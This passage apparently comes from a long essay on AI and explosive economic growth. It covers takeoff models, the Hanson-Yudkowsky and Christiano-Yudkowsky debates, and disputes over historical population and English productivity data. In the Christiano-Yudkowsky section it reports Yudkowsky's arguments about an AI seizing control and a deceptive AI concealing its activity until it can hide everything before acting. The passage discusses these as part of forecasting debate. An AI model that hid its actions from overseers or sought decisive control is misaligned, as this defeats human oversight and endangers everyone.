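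Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that implausible and applies the task model to AI research instead. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per computer. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computers are spread over more tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other.

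Tadepalli derives rates of return for capability and efficiency from recent trends, and both must be above 1. For capability, he uses measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, which had been doubling every four to seven months. The return is 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). Both returns are above 1 in 49% of his simulations.

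This changes Davidson's picture in two ways. First, progress can explode before AI research is fully automated, because the explosion depends on how fast the human share is shrinking, which people can measure now. Second, the most likely obstacle is efficiency rather than tasks that AI can't do. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations, and published estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten. The model leaves out the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments, so it could miss a bottleneck there.

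### Why the same method gives decades or years

Jones and Tonetti's model has much the same structure as Davidson's but uses very different input values. In both models, AI takes over tasks one at a time, the remaining tasks limit total output, and automated research speeds up the process.

| | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.3, later 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Effect on output if half of all costs become free | up 19% (with 0.2) | fourfold |
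| Pace of automation | 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year, or about 4% in the fast scenario | from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in about 3 years |
| Source of the pace | American industry since 1950 | training compute and algorithms |
| What the timeline measures | actual output | what AI could readily do |

The pace of automation matters most. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, the human share falls from 80% to 5% in about 160 years. At 4% a year, the same decline takes 70 years. In Davidson's model, AI causes it in less than three years.

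The elasticity matters less than it seems to, as long as workers can move to the tasks that remain. In Tadepalli's formula, people with unlimited help from machines can produce at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what they could produce alone, where α is the share of tasks that machines do and σ is the elasticity. If machines do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370 times as much with his elasticity of 0.61 and 18 times with an elasticity of 0.2. Either increase would be an upheaval if it happened in three years but could pass for ordinary growth if it took a century and a half.

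The two forecasts also cover different work. Davidson's 100% refers to cognitive tasks, while Jones and Tonetti count all tasks in the economy, including lifting, wiring and nursing. AI could therefore complete the takeoff Davidson describes in a few years while output rose much more slowly, because there were too few robots, factories and power stations. The lag would be shorter if AI that can do all cognitive tasks also reduced the time it takes to build them.

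## The argument that AI will bring a sudden change of regime

The models of Davidson and of Jones and Tonetti both assume that the rules of growth stay the same while AI takes over more tasks. People who expect a sudden change think the rules could change too. They make three claims. The first is that growth has moved to a much faster rate before, so the recent rate is not a limit. The second is that nobody could have predicted the new rate by extrapolating the old one. The third is that AI may become overwhelmingly powerful without first visibly speeding up the economy. The Industrial Revolution is good evidence for the first claim, weaker evidence for the second, and almost no evidence for the third.

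### The recent rate is not a ceiling

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses growth modes at the start of *Superintelligence* (2014). He estimates that a few hundred thousand years ago, humanity took about a million years to add enough productive capacity to keep another million people alive. By 5000 BC, after the arrival of farming, the same increase took two centuries, and in the modern economy it takes about ninety minutes. Bostrom then repeats Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles about every two weeks. An economy that doubles several times in one lifetime would have sounded as absurd to people in earlier eras as this forecast sounds now.

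The ninety-minute figure exaggerates the acceleration, because even an economy growing at a constant percentage rate adds a fixed amount in less and less time. Doubling times are a fairer measure, and they also fell enormously. Bostrom adds that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously need not rest on fitting curves to past growth.

Ege Erdil, of Erdil and Besiroglu, tried in 2022 to work out how soon another change might come. Suppose a growth mode has the same unknown chance of ending at every doubling of output. In Hanson's fit, hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.5, and industry has so far lasted about ten without ending. That makes two endings in 26.4 doublings. With no other information, the chance that the industrial mode ends within the next *x* doublings is

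1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

| Further doublings of world output | Years, at 20 years each | Chance that a new mode has begun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7% |
| 2 | 40 | 14% |
| 5 | 100 | 29% |
| 11 | 220 | 50% |

Anyone who gives even odds to a new mode within two doublings therefore needs evidence about AI itself that is about six times as likely if a new mode is that close as if it isn't. In 2022, Erdil didn't think such evidence existed, but AI has advanced a great deal since then.

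The table also depends heavily on the assumption of a constant chance. If the number of doublings instead follows a Pareto distribution, which allows a few modes to last extremely long, the even-odds point moves from 11 doublings to about 175. The economy would then be some 10^52 times its present size, which is physically implausible, so Erdil prefers the constant chance. Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, objects that two transitions are too few to show that there is a series. Erdil replies that nobody can assume the present growth rate will last forever either, so any long-range forecast needs some model. The two transitions show that growth rates can change, but they are far too few to predict when the next change will come.

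Erdil's reading also depends on the last change having been a distinct event. He described industry as a new mode that began in Britain and the Netherlands and then spread. Critics answered that even Britain had no sharp break in growth. By one estimate, its output grew by 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, and by 2% a year after that until the early 1900s. Even the earlier rate doubles output in a little over a century, compared with about 900 years in Hanson's farming mode. Erdil then suggested that the change ran from the early seventeenth century to the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815, and conceded that the evidence was less clear than he had thought. A change lasting nearly two centuries is sudden only if it is measured against the old economy's doubling time, as Hanson does.

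### Why extrapolation may miss the next change

Erdil argues that a forecaster in 1400 would have had little reason to pick industry as the next growth mode, because industry wasn't growing much faster than anything else. He estimates that past transitions became visible less than half a doubling time ahead, which today would mean less than ten years' warning.

The next change may also show up in a different quantity. Erdil compares growth modes to cooling aluminium vapour, which changes density when it condenses and again when it freezes. Close to absolute zero, the metal becomes a superconductor, which changes how it carries electricity, and someone tracking only its density would miss this change.

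Yudkowsky has a different objection to extrapolation, based on what causes growth. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008. In one, *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky distinguishes three kinds of forecasting problem. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before anybody has flown it because they understand each part precisely. For a project that resembles many earlier ones, the outside view, which predicts from how those projects went, works better. When the underlying causes change, he argues, both methods fail, and the most anyone can do is reason about the new causes and draw rough conclusions.

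Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. It depends on engineers who think at human speed. Minds that ran a million times faster would live through a year in 31 seconds, and if progress depended only on thinking speed, a doubling that used to take 18 months would take 47 seconds. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, other inputs would limit progress long before it got that fast. Yudkowsky claims only that progress should speed up, and doesn't say by how much.

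Yudkowsky makes little use of the Industrial Revolution because he thinks the most important cause of progress, the human brain, hardly changed during it. People improved their tools, and writing and science improved their methods, but they could not redesign their own brains. An AI that could rewrite itself would be able to improve the inventor as well as the inventions. He compares that only with the beginning of life and thinks farming sets "too low a standard". In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he does call farming a watershed, but mainly because it led to debt records, writing and people who could spend their whole lives on one subject.

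This is also why he rejects a single forecast for whatever comes next. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe in an economy that doubled every seven years. He sees no reason why growth driven by a self-improving AI should be as slow as Hanson's doubling time of one month.

Hanson answered that a theory of what drives progress should fit past progress. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and it did little to improve farming. Scientific thinking appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky replied that his theory was too complicated to yield such predictions, and that an invention could have a huge effect without changing how people invent. Hanson then asked how anyone could be confident in ideas that don't connect with the historical record. In *Intelligence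 Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later proposed that each side write down how much extra intelligence a given investment should produce, so that historical evidence could rule out some of the answers.

Hanson was only moderately confident in his own extrapolation, and told Yudkowsky there was a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series of growth modes would not continue. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later forecast in which the next transition takes roughly a decade, perhaps with another following within a year or two. Hanson thought a decade would give developers enough time to find problems through ordinary testing. His critic accepts that the trend exists but doesn't see what rule of inference justifies extending it.

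Erdil also moved towards reasoning about causes. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast, he and Besiroglu discuss how little of the economy AI had automated. The share was so small that extending the trend, as they say Hanson likes to do, would put full automation centuries away. They prefer to count the core abilities AI would need to speed up growth something like tenfold, and to ask how many it had gained in the previous 10 to 15 years. This is closer to Yudkowsky's method than to Hanson's, but it led them to expect human-level AI only after about three decades, which looks late after the progress of 2026.

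### From 5% growth straight to the end

In the 2021 dialogue between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky objects to Christiano's picture of a fast takeoff because he doesn't expect growth ever to reach 3,000% a year. He thinks growth will stay at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. Christiano pointed out that the actual rate was 3 or 4%. Yudkowsky's scenario is very different from Hanson's forecast because the economy never enters a new growth mode while people are alive.

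One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that AI may have to cross a threshold before it can keep improving itself. He compares this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each split causes 0.9994 more on average, the reaction dies out after about 1,700 splits for every original one. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006. Its radiation doubled every two minutes, so it grew about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes he let it run.

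The pile shows that a tiny change in design can decide whether a process grows at all, but not that growth will be fast as soon as it begins. Just above the threshold, the reaction grew slowly enough for Fermi to shut it down, and he had calculated in advance which layer of bricks would be enough to sustain it. For AI to jump, developers would have to go well past the threshold in one step. Yudkowsky raises the possibility that they could do so by finding a design that works and immediately giving it a hundred times as much computing power.

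His other reasons would apply even if AI improved smoothly. He argues that people could already design a vaccine in a day but then needed years to get permission to sell it, so designing one faster would barely affect output. An AI seizing control would not seek the kind of approval a company needs to put driverless cars on the road. Another reason is deception. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting, so a slight rise in its ability would abruptly change its behaviour.

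Smooth progress can also look like a jump from the outside. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

Christiano replies that AI should overtake human researchers at about the time it improves as fast as they do. He expects AI to double the speed of the whole field at some point, then perhaps to double it again after six months and once more after three. An AI that can become overwhelmingly powerful in a month should appear before one that can do it in a day, and would get there first. He asks why AI would overtake people only once it doubles its abilities every ten seconds, when a system that doubled them in a year would already be keeping up. By the same logic, human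 culture should have overtaken biological evolution when the two were about equally fast. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can measure such speeds, and asks what a graph of them would have on its vertical axis.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how investors will behave. Yudkowsky points out that important prototypes often come from projects that few people are funding. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny part of all research on transport, and they built gliders and test models before it, not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano thinks such a secret could stay hidden only because the industry was tiny and the invention nearly worthless at first. Christiano expects trillions of dollars to go into AI before it can take over the world, which would make it hard for anybody to get far ahead cheaply. He says he would move towards Yudkowsky's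 view if research spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

Christiano thinks it unlikely that every country would use regulation to stop AI from improving factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment. He also says that few firms would have to adopt it, since Google already made up about 1% of the American economy, and it and its peers might grow to 10 or 20%. Yudkowsky's point about vaccines and houses is good, but it applies less well to AI research, which developers can automate without the approval a vaccine needs. If AI sped up that research for several years, the spending on computers and power stations would probably raise output even if hospitals and builders changed nothing. Growth could stay at 5% only if this stage were very short.

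Christiano accepts one route to a sudden takeoff. If people refuse to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it can do, and then change their minds, he thinks a hard takeoff is very likely. AI's effects would then arrive suddenly even though its abilities had risen gradually.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet that would separate their views. Christiano proposed betting that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, and said that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the start of what Christiano predicted. But it was also compatible with Yudkowsky's own view, and he could win the bet only when the world ended. By December 2026 there had been no such year, which doesn't yet count against either of them.

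### One winner or many

Yudkowsky and Hanson both expect a sudden change, but only Yudkowsky expects a single AI to take over. In 2008, Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that one hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and thought Yudkowsky would give it more than 10%.

Hanson asks readers to imagine a company that improves its own tools in secret, uses the better tools to improve them again, and finally emerges able to dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. A few years later the team lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson concludes that good tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones from a large community.

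He also argues that innovators gain a smaller lead when others can copy them. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees couldn't copy the genes behind the human brain. The first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because other people could copy their farms and factories. Hanson allows that the first country to develop brain emulations might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but no more.

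Yudkowsky answers that people couldn't install an AI's improvements in their own heads. Hanson replies that other AIs could, and asks why an AI would go to war when it could trade. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, describes another way to get a single winner, in which a government with a lead in brain emulation scans a few loyal experts and runs millions of copies. Because the copies would all have the same aims, their conspiracy would be far easier to hold together than any human one. Hanson points out that twins fight too, and doubts that the copies would stay united.

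The speed of growth and the size of a lead are related, but by a second quantity, the time a rival needs to catch up. If two groups grow at the same rate and one starts later, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(delay / doubling time)

| Rival's delay | Output doubles every 15 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.004 | 1.06 | 2 |
| One year | 1.05 | 2 | 4,096 |

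A very fast growth mode produces only a modest lead if rivals can copy the leader within a month. But Hanson thinks the leading emulation project might be about a year ahead. Even with a doubling time of a month, the longest he forecasts, a leader that could grow on its own would grow about 4,000-fold in that year. He thinks the actual lead would be smaller because he expects the leader to start selling emulations early, to depend on suppliers who share the gains, and to leak what it knows. Past growth rates can't settle these claims about trade and secrecy.

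One group could also win without any change in the growth rate if it could stop the others from catching up, for example by controlling most of the world's computers. Bostrom therefore discusses the speed of takeoff and the front-runner's chance of a decisive strategic advantage in separate chapters. A comment in the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* similarly argues that one AI dominates only after it has pulled far ahead of the rest, so its superior intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth. The reply is that developers already don't know what their models can do during training or for some time afterwards. That could explain why nobody noticed the AI's early growth, but not why every rival failed to match it.

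## Does the historical record show a break or a continuing acceleration?

Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's single curve both depend on estimates of world population and output that go back thousands of years. Everyone in this debate agrees that growth has sped up since about 1500. They disagree mostly about the period between the spread of farming and 1500. If growth was already accelerating then, industrialization continued an old trend, but if growth only fluctuated around a low average, something changed in the last few centuries.

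### Where the early figures come from

Most of the early numbers go back to one book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. Kremer took his population series from the atlas, the United Nations and Edward Deevey, who later admitted that his treatment of the subject "was not very professional". DeLong (1998), whose output series Hanson used, took his population figures from Kremer. Angus Maddison, whose estimates many economists use for historical output, relied heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500.

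What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) considers six datasets of world population, but they aren't all independent. One of them, HYDE, draws on the atlas, whose totals stay close to earlier ones. DeLong warns that agreement between the sources doesn't make them correct. Estimates of early output add little evidence, because economists mostly derive them from population.

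In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane examines how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their population figures. Where they could, they worked backwards from a country's first census. Elsewhere they guessed how many people a given kind of economy could feed, or gave similar countries the same growth rate. They gave 35% of countries the same percentage growth between the years 1 and 1000. They estimated Burma's population back to 400 BC, but the only sources they cited were a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards. They were open about these methods and acknowledged that some of their figures were guesswork.

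McEvedy and Jones also preferred totals that lay on a smooth curve. They defended their figure for the year 1 by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone accepted. Their data are a poor test of the curve's shape because they assumed a shape when choosing the figures. Kremer, who used them as his main source, had thought that any bias in their figures ran against a smooth curve, but for the year 1 the bias favored one.

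### The population of the year 1

Kremer's totals, which DeLong summarises and Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, lists in more detail, imply the following growth rates:

| Period | World population, millions | Growth, % a year | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004 | 15,500 |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 0.06 | 1,200 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12 | 570 |
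| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04 | 1,560 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09 | 730 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21 | 330 |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51 | 140 |
| 1850–1950 | 1,200 to 2,500 | 0.73 | 94 |

The growth rate rises steadily in the last four rows but not before them. Before 1500, acceleration appears only in averages over long periods. Population grew by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and by 0.061% a year between then and 1500, so the growth rate seems to have risen by about 60%.

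If the population in the year 1 was 231 million, 36% more than Kremer's 170 million, both averages become 0.041% and the acceleration disappears. If it was 255 million, 50% more than Kremer's figure, growth slowed down after the year 1. A 36% error in the figure for 10,000 BC would matter much less, because it would be spread over ten thousand years instead of fifteen hundred.

Errors of this size are quite possible. Guinnane reports that population estimates for North America north of Mexico, just before Europeans arrived, once ranged from 1.2 to 18 million. Decades of research have narrowed the range to between 1.2 and 6.1 million, but the highest estimate is still about five times the lowest, even though the date is 1,500 years closer to the present.

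Christiano makes a similar calculation in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over that earlier period. Nobody thinks it grew that much, and Kremer's figures give 42-fold growth. But if population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same method gives 100-fold growth for the earlier period, which Christiano finds far more plausible. He provisionally accepts that the data can't show whether growth accelerated between the farming and industrial revolutions.

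### Garfinkel's review

Ben Garfinkel reached that conclusion in 2020, in the review that Christiano was answering. He compared two hypotheses. Under the hyperbolic one, the growth rate has tended to rise with the size of the economy ever since farming began. Under the alternative, the economy went through a phase transition around the Industrial Revolution, a relatively brief, one-off change from slow to fast growth.

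Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic growth law to population. The law's exponent, *b*, is 0 for exponential growth and 1 under Kremer's theory. Kremer had found a *b* of about 1 for the whole series, but that series includes the industrial era. Any lasting rise in the growth rate, even a single jump, gives a positive *b*. A population that stood still until 1700 and then grew by 2% a year would therefore pass the test for hyperbolic growth.

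So Garfinkel used only the data up to 1700. The confidence interval for *b* then ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. When he gave longer periods more weight, *b* was usually above zero, but mainly because of the stretch from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when population supposedly grew from 4 million to 5 million. This stretch matters because, without it, the table shows average growth of 0.07% a year before the year 1, slightly faster than in the fifteen centuries that followed.

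The result counts against Kremer's exact law more than against acceleration in general. Roodman objected that the review mostly tests whether the exponent *b* is 1, although any value above 0 eventually leads to infinite output. Garfinkel agreed that whether *b* is above 0 was the more important question. He also said he would call accurate data consistent with hyperbolic growth if the estimate of *b* was not significantly below 0.5. The upper end of his interval is about 0.5, so the data are borderline by this standard. Roodman's own estimate for world output, 0.55, is just outside the interval.

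Garfinkel then turned to archaeological datasets that, as far as he knew, economists had not yet analysed. Archaeologists can estimate a region's population over time by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, such as charcoal and bones, from each period. Most of the resulting population graphs show a sharp burst of growth, after which the population often levelled off or fell. Archaeologists often attribute the burst to the start of intensive farming. Growth during the bursts was about as fast as the usual estimates of growth for the years 1 to 1500. This suggests that farming raised growth quickly in each region and that little further acceleration followed for thousands of years.

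Christiano doubts that the graphs show this. The event that supposedly set off the burst differs from region to region, and he suspects that people date the start of intensive farming by when population rises. He also fitted curves to simulated histories in which growth accelerates continuously but with random shocks, and the results looked much like the archaeological graphs. Garfinkel himself thinks there is about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are nearly useless for this question, and that the other datasets probably are nearly useless for it.

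Garfinkel concludes that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. He leans towards the transition for reasons outside the data. Most economic historians describe the period as a transition. Joel Mokyr argues that earlier inventions such as the water mill and the printing press often transformed one industry before progress slowed, while the British inventions after 1760 kept leading to others. China at the time had roughly thirty times as many people as Britain and similar technology, but made little technical progress. Kremer's theory concerns everyone who can exchange ideas and doesn't predict where growth will start, so the comparison with China shows a gap in the theory but doesn't refute it.

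### Free parameters and many causes

Christiano replies that people who throw out bad data should return to whatever they found plausible beforehand, and that continuous acceleration is the more plausible starting point. A model with three separate exponentials needs a growth rate for each era and a date for each change. With that many adjustable numbers, it can fit well even if it is wrong, and each particular version of it is less likely to be true. He adds that people consider three eras only because farming and industry are traditionally seen as revolutions. He thinks Garfinkel can't rely on that tradition while dismissing other guesswork about the distant past.

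Garfinkel answers that the three kinds of society were very different. Nomadic hunters couldn't accumulate tools and buildings as farmers could, and farmers had no organised research. He would be surprised if one variable, a few constants and random noise could describe ten thousand years of such varied history. Both views are reasonable priors, and the data are too poor to decide between them.

Christiano also argues that three exponentials fit the period after 1500 very badly. Population growth rose from 0.09% a year to 0.21%, then 0.51% and 0.73%, with no single switch from one constant rate to another. Christiano thinks these are also the only centuries for which Garfinkel trusts the data. Garfinkel replies that even these data are poor, and that a transition doesn't have to look like one exponential overtaking another, especially when it spreads slowly around the world. The population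 figures for 1500 to 1800 are guesses for most countries, and even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also gave the Old World a large one-time boost.

This defends the transition hypothesis well but makes it harder to test. If the transition can last three or four centuries and take any shape, almost no population series could rule it out. The hypothesis then differs from continuous acceleration mainly in what it predicts for later centuries.

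Garfinkel and Christiano also disagree about causes. Garfinkel lists seven features of farming societies that had changed by the industrial era. For example, nearly everyone was poor and uneducated, goods and news travelled no faster than ships and horses, and science contributed almost nothing to production. Christiano points out that a longer list makes a sudden break less likely. If seven separate changes each raised growth a little, growth would rise smoothly unless they all happened at once. He makes an exception for farming, where a single change could be enough to produce a jump.

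Garfinkel replies that the changes did happen within the same few centuries, whether or not anyone can explain why, and that some of them caused others. In Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines, and the machines then kept productivity rising. Christiano answers that if growth had already sped up a great deal before this tipping point, he would want to forecast that earlier acceleration. A chain of causes makes it less of a coincidence that everything changed together, but Allen's chain took a century or more, so it explains a gradual transition better than a sudden one.

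Roodman also objects that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that the seeds of every economic revolution existed 12,000 years ago (two million years ago in Hanson's version) and only needed time to grow large enough to measure. He knows of no simple theory in which the present state of an economy produces a new growth mode.

The two sides' forecasts differ less than their accounts of history. Garfinkel thinks that even someone who is certain that history divides into separate eras should consider at least one more jump more likely than not, because there have already been two. Christiano concludes only "maybe, maybe not" from long-run growth.

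### Roodman's check on the nineteenth century

Roodman's model allows a more precise test because it includes random shocks and so predicts how far output should stray from its trend. In his post for Open Philanthropy, he fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was higher than in 95% of them. He then added the 1820 figure, refitted the model and simulated the years to 1870. Actual output was again surprisingly high, and the same thing happened for 1913, even though the model by then included the rapid growth of the previous century.

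He ran this check for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with no connection between neighbouring dates. But the consecutive results for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above 90%. With 14 independent results, the chance of three in a row that high anywhere in the series is about 1%. The four results since 1990 were all low. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that his model isn't flexible enough for an event as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

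This is the best statistical evidence for a break, and it comes from Roodman, who built the leading model of continuous acceleration. It depends little on whether growth sped up in ancient times, but it does depend on rough estimates of output in 1600 and 1700. Growth stayed above the model's predictions for about a century, which suggests that the break was a long period of unusually fast acceleration rather than a jump in a single decade. The low results since 1990 count against the acceleration still continuing. Roodman now thinks that growth may well accelerate in episodes, and sees a significant chance that all of them are in the past.

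### England since 1250

England has much better records than the world as a whole. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated its productivity from wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for these centuries. When the amount of land is fixed, more workers mean lower wages. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved England's population, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown, the same number of people would have earned more. After 1630, wages and population both rose, so productivity must have been increasing.

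They let the model choose when growth began, from any decade between 1550 and 1800, and the most likely date was 1600. In their simplest version, the probability that growth began before 1640 was 59%, and the probability that it began before 1680 was 73%. How much it sped up later depends on what else the model includes:

| Version of the model | Productivity growth per decade before 1600 | 1600–1800 | After 1810 |
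|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land becoming less important | 0% | 2% | 5% |

If the model assumes that land keeps its old role in production, productivity growth jumps dramatically around 1810. If it allows land to become less important, most of that break disappears. The paper's preferred estimates use the second version and put productivity growth at 1 to 4% per decade before 1800 and 3 to 8% afterwards. These are 95% ranges, and they overlap slightly. The economy still grew much faster in the nineteenth century, but in the model, a large part of the change comes from the shift away from land.

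Bouscasse and colleagues' results can't show whether productivity growth rose suddenly or gradually. Their model allows the average growth rate to change only twice, with the second change fixed in advance at 1810, so even a smooth acceleration would appear as sudden changes.

The results are also consistent with slow growth in England before 1600. Kremer's data imply that productivity grew about 0.4% per decade between 1200 and 1500, which is too slow for the English records to distinguish from zero. But his law, which makes growth proportional to population, does not easily explain the later rate of 5% per decade. World population grew 2.8-fold between 1500 and 1850, which would have raised growth from 0.4% to only about 1.1% per decade.

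Other estimates support a modest acceleration. Crafts finds productivity growth of about 4% per decade until 1830 and 7% afterwards. In Broadberry's figures, which Crafts reproduces, output per head (in 1990 dollars) was $1,090 in 1400 and $1,100 in 1650, but had reached $1,630 by 1700. The same figures show a 40% rise between 1348 and 1400, mostly because the Black Death left more land for each survivor. Gregory Clark's estimates, by contrast, put English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of the difference between their estimates and the best-known version of Clark's series to an error in Clark's series.

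Holland's history shows how hard it would have been at the time to recognise the start of lasting growth. Its output per head rose by 60% between 1500 and 1600, more than England's had in any century until then, but by only 3% over the next 150 years. To an observer in 1700, England's recent growth could have looked like another temporary boom.

### Why world and national series look different

A world total can rise smoothly even if every country in it changes abruptly. Suppose ten economies start at equal size and each grows by 0.2% a year until its growth rate suddenly jumps to 2%, with one economy jumping every 15 years. The growth rate of the total is about 0.4% when the first economy jumps, 0.9% after 30 years, 1.4% after 60 and 2% after 135. Someone who saw only the total could not tell that each economy had changed suddenly. The smoothness of world output is therefore weak evidence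 that growth changed smoothly in the places where the change began.

The English series is better evidence on that point. It shows growth starting about 160 years before the usual date of the Industrial Revolution and speeding up again in the nineteenth century. England changed gradually in calendar time, so Christiano's view doesn't depend on an averaging effect.

World and national series also measure different things. World population growth more than doubled after 1500, when Britain was too small to have much effect on the total. American crops and wider trade are more likely causes. Population and total output can grow even while people become poorer. In Broadberry's figures, China's output per head fell from $909 in 1500 to $737 in 1750. Roodman's curve counts extra output from a larger population as growth, but a productivity series doesn't.

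World growth rose in each period between 1000 and 1950, and England's productivity growth increased in stages over more than two centuries. Both patterns support continuous acceleration, though the figures before 1500 no longer count as evidence for it. England's three and a half centuries without measurable productivity growth and Roodman's finding that the nineteenth century was exceptional support a phase transition, but one that lasted for generations.

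In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky considers continuous acceleration a reasonable but ambiguous fit, and suggests that perfect data might show smooth acceleration in some periods and distinct growth modes in others. He thinks his argument that AI could cause explosive growth would still hold if the hyperbolic trend were false, because it rests mainly on economic theory about what happens when machines do the research and the production. It would lose some support, since ten thousand years of history would no longer be evidence for the feedback loop between ideas and output.

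## How a bottleneck was removed: land then, labour now

Growth can speed up for different reasons, so the Industrial Revolution would be a better guide to AI if both removed the same kind of limit on production. In England that limit was land. Labour may be the equivalent limit today, and AI might remove it.

### Why fixed land held back growth

Before industrialisation, land supplied most of the energy as well as the food. Fodder for horses and oxen, bread for labourers, and firewood all came from it. When the population grew, people had to farm poorer land or work the same fields harder, so each extra worker added less output than the one before.

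Bouscasse and colleagues, who dated the start of English productivity growth, describe this with the formula

Y = A · Z^α · K^β · L^(1−α−β)

where Y is output, A is technology, Z is land, K is capital and L is labour. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Their estimates for the years before 1760 are 0.54 for land and 0.23 each for capital and labour. If capital and labour both doubled while land stayed fixed, output would rise by a factor of 2^0.46, or 38%, and output per worker would fall by 31%. Technology would have to improve by 45% to make up for that. At 2% a decade, England's rate after 1600, this would take almost two centuries.

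The figure for land comes from the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population but left the land unchanged. Between 1340 and 1360, wages rose by about 0.7% for every 1% fall in population. Allowing for capital to adjust lowers this figure to 0.54. The exact number is uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, without capital, land's share of production is 70% if land and labour substitute for each other fairly easily and 46% if they are complements.

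### What land rents reveal

After 1760, England's population and capital grew very fast. Real wages slipped a little between 1730 and 1800, because population growth cancelled out productivity gains, and then rose sharply. Rents rose only modestly, even though having so many more people and so much more capital using the same fields should have made them soar.

The model turns this into an estimate of how much land still mattered. It assumes that each input earns what it adds to output, which means that

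total rent / total wages = α / (1 − α − β)

If land had kept its old role, rents would have grown as fast as the total wage bill. They grew much more slowly, so α must have fallen.

| | Before 1760 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on land | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Exponent on capital | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Exponent on labour | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Total rent as a multiple of total wages | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Output if capital and labour both double | up 38% | up 64% |
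| Output per worker if both double | down 31% | down 18% |

The change also weakened the Malthusian drag of population growth on wages. A version of the model that allows for changes in working days estimates α at 0.49. At that value, productivity growth of 3% a decade eventually doubles wages. The same productivity growth would quadruple them if α were half as large.

Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity growth from sources other than the escape from land more than doubled. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the implications for AI, therefore goes too far in claiming that the escape from land would have been enough to produce the observed growth without any other gain in productivity.

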